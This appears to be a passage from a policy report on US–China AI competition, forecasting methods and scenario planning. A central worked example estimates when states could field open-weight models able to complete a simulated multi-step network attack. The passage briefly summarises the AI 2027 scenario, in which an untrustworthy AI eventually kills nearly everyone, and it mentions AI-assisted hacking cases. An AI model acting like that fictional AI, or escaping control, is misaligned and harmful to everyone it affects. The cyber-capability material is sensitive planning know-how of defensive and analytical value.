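| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | Bessent expects the two sides to share ways of testing models before release | Whether it will lead to any limits |
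| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one | Bessent says it will carry prompt warnings of serious incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers, and what follows an alert |
| Military AI | No joint text | Bessent says humans must take part in major decisions | What "major" means, and how anyone would check |
| The term "super intelligence" | No joint text | The White House says both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing says only that it respects the American wording |

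Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Bessent gave his account of the dialogue and the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel. One Cold War model is the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version would have to cover cases such as the one Christopher LaRoche raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure and their government has to convince the other that it did not order an attack.

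A written definition of an incident would be the clearest sign of progress, and the two sides could agree on one without settling any larger dispute. Their leaders' public positions remain far apart. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's government also wants the United Nations to have a central role.

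### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI or make any promise to China.

The companies added deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety, and to announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is looser, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of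 AI accord on Thursday*.

No law requires companies to meet these deadlines, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The accord matters for international cooperation mainly as preparation. If the auditors get real access and publish something that outsiders can check, Washington will know more about what its companies are doing and could promise more on their behalf. The accord will do little for any future agreement with China if each company chooses a friendly auditor and keeps the results private.

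### Would slowing down help, or give up the lead?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea (Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026)). ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, so neither commitment requires slower training.

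Supporters of pacing want time to understand models before building stronger ones. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are. Pacing would also give defenders longer to repair software. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so China would probably slow down somewhat too.

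Opponents reply that China would use a pause to catch up. Trump says the United States cannot let China take the lead, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Opponents can also point out that companies keep receiving chips during a pause, so they could make up much of the lost progress soon afterwards, and the pause would improve safety less than its length suggests.

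Whether American companies can pause without China depends largely on how long the pause lasts. If they have a six-month lead, a two-month pause by all the leading companies would shrink it by at most a third. A 12-month pause would put China six months ahead if its companies kept their usual pace, or level if they slowed by half. The American companies could therefore keep most of their lead through a short pause without Chinese cooperation, provided they stop together. A long pause would require China to pause as well, and neither government can yet check that the other has done so.

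## Asking expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Planners have to ask people for their judgement on questions they can't answer by extrapolating trends, such as whether Washington and Beijing will agree to a pause, or whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their models' weights. The answers are useful only if the questions are precise enough for the answers to be scored, and if someone records the scores.

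### Writing a question that can be scored

To be scorable, a question must specify a capability, an actor, a date and the source used to settle it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024) is a good example. The initiative, a public platform run by RAND, asked in October 2024 whether a Chinese organisation's model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. RAND specified which of the site's rankings counted and defined a Chinese organisation by its headquarters, its main place of work or its ownership. The answer was yes, because DeepSeek's R1 came third on 23 January 2025.

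The prediction in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* is harder to settle. It requires a Chinese model to reach first place on a major ranking and be strong enough to affect what practitioners think, and two fair judges could disagree about whether a model meets the second condition. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) avoids this problem by naming one ranking, one day (13 November 2026) and a rule for ties. In early 2026 its forecasters gave Chinese organisations a 10% chance.

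The result of a forecasting question can mislead. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, and the question resolved as yes in May 2024. Yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, so someone who read only the result could wrongly think that China had caught up with the United States.

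The source needed to resolve a forecasting question can also disappear. Metaculus users gave a 90% chance to *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that had required companies to report such runs. A question that depends on a government's announcement needs a second source that can resolve it.

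"Will China catch up?" could become three questions:

1. On 31 December 2027, will a model from an organisation with headquarters in mainland China have the highest score on the ECI?
2. On that date, will the best Chinese model score at least as high as the best American model did on 30 September 2027?
3. Before 1 July 2027, will AISI or CAISI report that a Chinese open-weight model completed The Last Ones in at least six of ten attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens in each?

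The first question is about taking the lead, the second about cutting the lag to three months, and the third about one dangerous skill. Epoch AI sometimes revises its scores, so the first two should use its data as published on a fixed day, such as 31 January 2028. The answer to the third could easily differ from the answers to the first two. Epoch AI's smallest recorded lag for China is four months, so a yes to the second would require a new record, while the hacking lags measured in 2026 suggest a yes to the third by spring. But the answer to the third would also be no if neither institute tested a suitable model, so a planner should ask separately whether either will publish such a test.

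### How definitions move the date of general AI

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expects this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone chosen for an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

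In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed much earlier dates, August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The weaker version has to pass a short list of tests, including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The stronger one has to hold a long conversation without judges identifying it as a machine, and assemble a model car. A system could meet either set of requirements without being able to replace a good lawyer.

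The two groups of forecasters are also different people. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the midpoint only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the date with an even chance is closer to 2057.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has clearer evidence that wording matters. In its late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it randomly varied the question. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave a 50% chance by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

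80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that all now expect AGI sooner than they used to, and that none seems especially reliable. A planner should treat their dates as a range and give more attention to their reasons, such as which bottleneck they expect to last.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

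Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

RAND's crowd gave the Chatbot Arena question a final probability of 30%, so its score was (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Suppose forecaster A also said 30% and forecaster B said 60%. B's score of 0.16 looks far better. But suppose both gave those same probabilities on ten similar questions and only three of the events happened:

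| Forecaster | Score on each of the 3 that happened | Score on each of the 7 that did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| B, always 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

A was the better forecaster, which nobody could have told from the first question. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from chance, and the forecaster can't reduce it. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

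For questions with several possible answers, scorers usually add up the squared errors for all of them. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), the crowd gave a 44% chance to the range from 17% to 19% and a 21% chance to the correct range, from 15% to 17%. Its score was 0.89, slightly worse than the 0.80 it would have got by giving all five ranges an equal chance. This method gives no credit for favouring the range next to the correct one, though some other scoring rules do.

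### Why pooling helps

Different people make different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts cancels some of them. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.387. The average forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. The improvement is always equal to the variance of the forecasts:

score of the average = average score − variance

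The pooled forecast therefore always does at least as well as its typical member, though the best member may do better. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as those that would arise if all three people relied on the same contaminated benchmark.

People combining forecasts can also give more weight to forecasters with good records, or push the average away from 50%. If several forecasters have different evidence and each says 70%, all the evidence together probably justifies more than 70%. One way to push the average is to raise the odds to a power. For example, a power of 2 turns odds of 2.33 (70%) into 5.44 (about 84%). This adjustment would be a mistake if the forecasters had all relied on the same article.

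A prediction market pools forecasts through prices. People trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%.

### The intelligence tournament and its disputed result

The US agency IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, tested these methods in a tournament between 2010 and 2015. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it. The project trained people to use base rates and avoid common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to its superforecasters' predictions.

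AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects Tetlock's estimates of what made forecasts more accurate. Putting ordinary forecasters in teams made them about 10% more accurate than the crowd. Prediction markets did about 20% better than those teams, and superforecasters working in teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score, so a 20% improvement would lower a score from 0.25 to 0.20.

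No published study shows that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%, the claim for which the project is best known. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the study behind the claim compared the project's best pooling method with a classified prediction market. The pooling method was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. But it combined forecasts from superforecasters and many ordinary forecasters, and nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

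technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that much of the advantage came from the pooling. When the project's forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs, and their simple average did notably worse. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. Nor was it a clean test of expertise, because analysts could answer questions outside their field. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble.

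Researchers also dispute whether the classified market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) objected to the conclusion that the market was more accurate, and *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) defended it. technicalities and Misha_Yagudin note that the analysts' average scores on the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and closely followed how well each analyst did with their own forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

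The agencies hardly used the prediction market. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it, and its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials about why. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, a lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and doubts or ignorance about the tools' accuracy in 48%. Perry World House (2022) recommended a new platform in a central office such as ODNI, with classified and unclassified versions. It preferred pooled forecasts to a market because markets work poorly when few people are allowed to trade.

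The tournament evidence supports pooling forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or two, when forecasters can learn from their results, but it offers little support for a pooled forecast about 2035.

### What panels and platforms have forecast about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of April and May 2026 shows that a panel can badly underestimate AI progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours (Naam gives four hours). Most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

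The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in under six months. After an earlier survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concluded from benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. To forecast benchmark levels a year ahead, a planner should therefore start from the trend and use the panel to look for reasons the trend might not hold.

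Panels change their forecasts over time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Their 2026 answers imply about 40%, though the definitions differ. Five specialists in the field gave 46% in 2022, but that is too small a group to show that specialists forecast better.

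Panel results are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented some answers as the probabilities of different AI futures, when the panel had estimated what share of its members would later choose each one. These can differ because panelists who are all 60% sure of a scenario may expect nearly all the panel to choose it if it happens. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

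RAND asked forecasters more directly about rival states. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) set a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and a deadline of 1 June 2027. By December 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd gave an American developer an 81% chance and a foreign one 55%. The 55% looks high because, by the arithmetic used earlier for a 10^26 run, a 10^27 run would occupy about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, roughly an eighth of all the computing power China owns.

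The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions. Planners can still use the archive to see how often a crowd was right, but they need another platform for new questions.

The main advantage of a live platform is that its forecasts update quickly. On Good Judgment Open's question about the leading developer, OpenAI's chance rose by 11 percentage points in a month while Google's fell by 12. Long-range questions attract much less attention. Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) showed a 25% chance, but only 17 people had answered, and its rule that ambiguous cases count as yes could push the figure up.

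### Rare events and secrets

Scoring works poorly for the events that worry security planners most. Suppose a type of attack has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. A forecaster who says 5% will score only 0.0016 worse on average than one who says 1%, despite overstating the danger fivefold. Across 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that no attack happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time would have a perfect record. Scoring therefore can't show whether a probability given for nuclear war or a major AI attack is right.

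Secrecy causes a different problem, because the true answer may never become public. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* asked whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, to be judged by public information as of 2038. The ten-year wait gives secrets time to come out, though an answer of no could still mean only that a government had kept its secret. The wait also means that the forecasts will be scored too late to help anyone planning for the 2020s.

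Classified platforms can settle some of these questions sooner, but they draw on a smaller and less varied crowd. Access to secrets can also mislead people. In experiments cited in the discussion of the article by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, people gave information more weight when they knew it was secret.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems forecast almost as well as the best people on short public questions. From January to April 2026, Metaculus (2026) ran a tournament with 173 AI forecasters (bots) and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus pooled the ten best bots into a team, which scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) on a scale where zero means the bots were as accurate as the professionals and a negative score means they were less accurate. In the second quarter of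 2025, the bots had scored −20.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Pooling forecasts helped the bots, but teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a similarly close result in another Metaculus contest that spring, where people took the first two places and a bot came third.

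Other evidence is weaker. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test. However, Lightning Rod sells forecasting AI, and the superforecasters had answered a different set of questions from the AI systems, in 2024. Many papers test models on past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting those results because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

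It is not settled whether bots will become much better forecasters than people. Astral Codex Ten expects them to outperform the best human forecasters within a year if the trend continues. It also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance causes most of the remaining error.

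AI forecasters are already useful for routine updates. In Astral Codex Ten's trial, one forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that rate, a ministry could update 200 questions every month for about $1,600, work that would take people weeks.

Intelligence agencies would find it harder to use these systems on classified questions. The bot that won Metaculus' tournament sends its searches and questions to several outside companies, according to its maker. An agency that did this would reveal what it wanted to know. It could instead run an open-weight model on a closed network, but the model would have no live news unless staff brought it in. Its accuracy in public tournaments would then no longer be a reliable guide to how well it would forecast for the agency. A rival could also publish false stories for the bots to find.

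The bots' records are also weak evidence of how well they forecast unprecedented events. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%, but neither has a record on treaties of this kind, and the article gives no deadline by which to score the forecasts.

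## Combining the evidence into a forecast, scenarios and warning signs

The example question is when a state outside the United States and China could run, on hardware it controls, a model able to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The answer depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up and how long a state needs to get the hardware. A planner concerned with real attacks must also estimate how long a hacking unit needs to start using the model. Open-weight models have already passed the lenient threshold of one completion in ten attempts, so a planner can score that part of the forecast.

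### Scoring the part that has already happened

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack. The evidence on how soon an open model would do the same was mixed. Epoch AI had estimated that open models lagged by three months on average on general tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for the open models of 2025, though it did not publish this until later. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI had seen Kimi K3 complete the attack once in ten attempts, so the lag between the two models was a little over three and a half months.

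Suppose that in April one forecaster treated every lag from six to ten months as equally likely. A second gave a 25% chance to three months, 50% to six and 25% to ten. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

| An open-weight model completes the attack by | First forecaster | Score | Second forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | 0% | 1.00 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 31 October 2026 | 20% | 0.64 | 75% | 0.06 |
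| 28 February 2027 | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.55** | | **0.21** |

The first forecaster used the evidence on the right skill and still did worse, because the range came from older models and the lag was shrinking. However, both forecasters were invented with hindsight, and a single event settles all three dates, so this is only one test. Kimi K3 may also have been lucky, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

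### Adding hardware and fielding

This example uses a state that has a hacking unit but had no servers set aside for a model of Kimi K3's size in July 2026. For each stage, the planner can choose short, middle and long durations and give them chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. The durations below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. The first row applies only to the strict threshold of six completions in ten.

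| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model reaches the strict threshold | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| The state gets the hardware | 0 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| The hacking unit fields the model | 4 months | 8 months | 18 months |

The middle lag is slightly longer than AISI's four to seven months because Moonshot and Z.ai both expect delays. The short lag allows for an already available model that neither institute has reported testing. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek open model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks run by the testing company Vals, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best hacking model, which only trusted partners can use. This result makes the short lag plausible, although Vals's tests differ from AISI's.

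A state might find 16 suitable chips immediately in a national computing centre, buy them through an ordinary tender, or wait months for an export licence. For fielding, the middle case is the eight months that Project Maven took. The short case reflects how quickly skilled people have used AI in attacks. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Lawfare also cautions that open-weight models speed up experts' work but cannot run a whole campaign on their own. Fielding would take longer for a unit that wants a model to carry out an entire attack, or for one that has to wait for legal and security approval.

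The three stages have 27 combinations of cases. For each combination, the planner multiplies the chances and adds the months. The combination of three middle cases, for example, has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and takes 18 months (8 + 2 + 8), ending in January 2028. The probability for a given date is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that finish by then.

The forecast for the strict threshold also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing weights. The table assumes a 20% chance that they stop before an open model reaches the threshold. It also assumes that, if they stop, the state finds no other route before 2029, which is slightly too pessimistic because the state could try to train or steal a model. The forecast for the lenient threshold is unaffected because Kimi K3's weights are already public and nobody can withdraw them.

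| By the end of | Lenient: can run it | Lenient: has fielded it | Strict: can run it | Strict: has fielded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 75% | 6% | 5% | Under 1% |
| June 2027 | Over 95% | 63% | 50% | 4% |
| December 2027 | Over 95% | 75% | 75% | 26% |
| June 2028 | Over 95% | 94% | 80% | 59% |
| December 2028 | Over 95% | Over 95% | 80% | 73% |

The table shows "under 1%" instead of 0% and "over 95%" instead of 100%, because the calculation uses only three durations per stage and so doesn't account for surprises.

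The example question concerns the first state to succeed, and several governments already have suitable servers. Under the lenient threshold, the chance that at least one state outside the United States and China can already run such a model is over 95%. Under the strict threshold, it is about 20% by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of June 2027 and 80% by the end of 2027.

Fielding time accounts for 71% of the variance in the forecast for actual use. With the other stages at their middle values, changing the fielding time from short to long raises the total from 14 months to 28. The same change to the lag raises it from 15 to 22, and to the hardware stage from 16 to 22. A planner would therefore learn more from finding out how quickly hacking units approve new software than from another estimate of the lag. The lag matters most if the question is only who could run the model.

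A judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides a rough check on the forecast. The NCSC considers Russia and China highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. In British official usage, "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%. That is higher than most of the probabilities in the strict forecast, as it should be, because the NCSC's judgement covers any routine use of AI, while the forecast covers one demanding skill.

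### Why the stages are not independent

Multiplying the chances assumes that a delay at one stage doesn't make a delay at another more likely. The chance that all three stages take the long duration is then 0.25³, or 1.6%.

A closed release policy would break the assumption that delays in the three stages are independent. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the first stage would take longer. The state would also put off buying servers, because it would not know what size of model they had to run. Its hacking unit would have no newer model to practise on, so it would be less prepared when one became available. If such a policy has a 20% chance of delaying all three stages, the chance of a long delay is at least 20%, more than twelve times the figure from multiplying the three separate probabilities. The forecast therefore treats closed releases as a separate case.

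A shared cause can also speed up several stages. A state that expected war might buy servers without a tender and shorten its tests.

The same problem arises when a planner estimates the chance that at least one of several states will field a capability by some date. If 20 states each had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 88%. But if all 20 are waiting for the same few companies to publish a model, it could be close to 10%.

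### Scenarios for what has no usable probability

A planner can roughly estimate the chance of a closed release because Chinese companies have chosen between open and closed releases several times. No such record exists for AI far beyond human ability, or for a government taking over its country's AI companies. For these cases, planners write scenarios, descriptions of possible futures that help them find weaknesses in a plan.

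Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman set out eight futures in an essay for Foreign Affairs, which the site Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The futures combine the possible answers to three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off and remain uneven across tasks, whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using and copying what others invent.

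| | China racing | China not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | World One: an arms race | World Two: the United States alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | World Three: rapid spread to many actors | World Four: a brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | World Five: a long contest of innovation | World Six: a comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | World Seven: a race to win users abroad | World Eight: AI spreads like many earlier technologies |

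The value of export controls depends heavily on which world is real. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls as far as officials could enforce them. In World Seven, controls would do less good and might harm American companies competing for foreign customers. Disagreements between officials about chip exports may therefore stem from different views of how easy AI is to copy.

The evidence from 2026 does not place the present clearly in any one of the eight worlds. A lag of about six months falls between easy and hard copying, and Chinese companies are both training strong models and spreading them widely. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that reality will often fall between the two answers to a question. The three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence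 in World Two, so a planner can't calculate the chance of each world by multiplying three separate probabilities. The essay is written from Washington's point of view, so other governments have to work out what each world would mean for them.

*AI 2027* tells one story in detail. A fictional American company automates more and more of its own research, while China starts gathering its leading researchers and much of its computing power at one protected site. Chinese spies later steal the weights of one of the company's models. The story splits into two endings when the company finds signs that its newest AI cannot be trusted. The company either races on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, or slows down, and people keep control. Planners can use a detailed sequence like this to check the order of events, such as whether a security upgrade would be finished before the theft. But every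 added detail makes the whole story less likely, so they should not treat its dates as a forecast.

The AI 2030 scenarios from the British Government Office for Science cover more of ordinary life. They vary AI's capability, ownership, safety, use and international setting to produce five futures. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open-source models appear in the late 2020s. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", capable but fairly narrow systems take jobs and cause a public backlash. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems and widespread misuse. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a very general system enters the economy before anyone can test it fully. "AI Disappoints" has slow progress and little adoption, which makes it a useful corrective to forecasts that consider only how fast AI will advance.

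### Testing a plan against all of them

Sullivan and Feldman suggest first checking that a policy works in the world that seems most likely. Officials should then look at the worlds where the country is most exposed, and favour policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. The table applies this to a medium-sized state that plans to buy servers and rely on Chinese open-weight models.

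| Scenario | What happens to the plan | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| World One | The best models advance quickly, and Beijing probably stops sharing its own | An agreement with an ally for access to its models |
| World Seven | The plan works well, though both powers press the state to use their systems | Servers that can run models from either country |
| *AI 2027* | Both powers guard their models, and theft makes them stricter | Early agreements on access, and better security for the state's own servers |
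| "AI 'Wild West'" | Criminals and rivals run the same models | Faster repair of vulnerable networks |
| "AI Disappoints" | The servers stand partly idle | Leasing, or servers that suit other scientific work |

Adding a second source of models helps in the first three cases and costs little in the others. Repairing networks helps in all five. A ten-year contract for one company's hardware would fail in several and be hard to undo.

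A team writing a scenario on its own can include only what it thinks of. In a war game, other people play the rival and look for moves the planners missed. A game can also show that two ministries each expect the other to make a decision, or that an official needs information nobody collects.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition over advanced AI. They describe races that became unstable, agreements that players struggled to keep, and the importance of cybersecurity. These patterns suggest problems worth studying, but they do not show how often governments would race, because the same designers wrote the rules for every group and players face no consequences for losing.

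Organisers can also ignore a result they dislike. When the Japanese navy rehearsed the attack on Midway in May 1942, the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two aircraft carriers. The admiral in charge overruled him and reduced the loss to one. A month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle. The game had exposed a danger that the navy should have examined, even though it did not predict the battle and a different roll of the dice might have spared both carriers.

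### Forecasts that failed

In July 1948, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could complete an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably do so by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum repeated both dates, although an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September.

The analysts had based their forecast largely on the Soviet Union's uranium supply, which they underestimated. Soviet forces had seized German stocks and opened mines in Eastern Europe. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had also passed on the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. An AI forecast that counted only the chips a rival obtained legally would repeat both mistakes, because it would leave out other supplies and theft.

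Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a related assumption about AI. In its assessment of the threat up to 2025, it judged that the more sophisticated uses of AI in hacking were highly likely to remain restricted to attackers with resources such as good training data. Having that data matters less once attackers can download a strong model, because the developer has already trained it.

DeepSeek, by contrast, surprised investors and officials mainly because few of them had been following Chinese releases. On 27 January 2025, a week after the company released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. But DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November and published V3, along with its low training cost, in December. R1 trailed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months, close to the usual lag. RAND's forecasters had also given a Chinese model a 30% chance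 of reaching the top three on Chatbot Arena.

Even people who test unreleased models can be badly wrong. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50 in tokens. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Zorz reports that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended, so the result slightly exaggerates the error. But a forecast that allowed no chance of success within the year would have been far too confident.

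### Warning signs

Planners can respond faster if they decide in advance which events would change the forecast. American air sampling detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because the Air Force already knew what to look for. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that this was a sign of a secret bomb project. He could recognize the sign only because he knew what those scientists normally published.

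Most warning signs have more than one explanation. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a closed release policy at 20%, and six months pass without a stronger Chinese open-weight model. Such a gap might occur in 80% of cases with a closed policy and 30% of cases without one, since a shortage of chips can also delay a release. (Both figures are invented.) The revised chance is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

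The gap doubles the estimated probability of a closed policy, but another cause is still more likely. The gap also lowers, from 73% to 54%, the estimated probability that the state will have fielded a model at the strict threshold by December 2028.

The thresholds below are judgements, and a planner should record any change to them before new data arrive.

| Sign | Threshold | Where to look | Forecast it changes |
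|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Chinese memory for over 500,000 Huawei AI chips a year, twice the 2026 estimate | Epoch AI's supply estimates; studies of dismantled chips | Raise China's compute forecast and shorten its expected lag |
| Release delay | Six months without a stronger Chinese open-weight model | Developers' download pages | Raise the chance of closed releases from 20% to about 40% |
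| Closed releases | Two leading Chinese developers withhold their best weights for over three months | Licences and company statements | Make closed releases the central case |
| Network attack test | An open-weight model completes the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts | AISI or CAISI | End the lag stage and start counting hardware and fielding time |
| Harder network test | An open-weight model solves Zero Energy once | AISI | Bring forward deadlines for defending well-protected networks |
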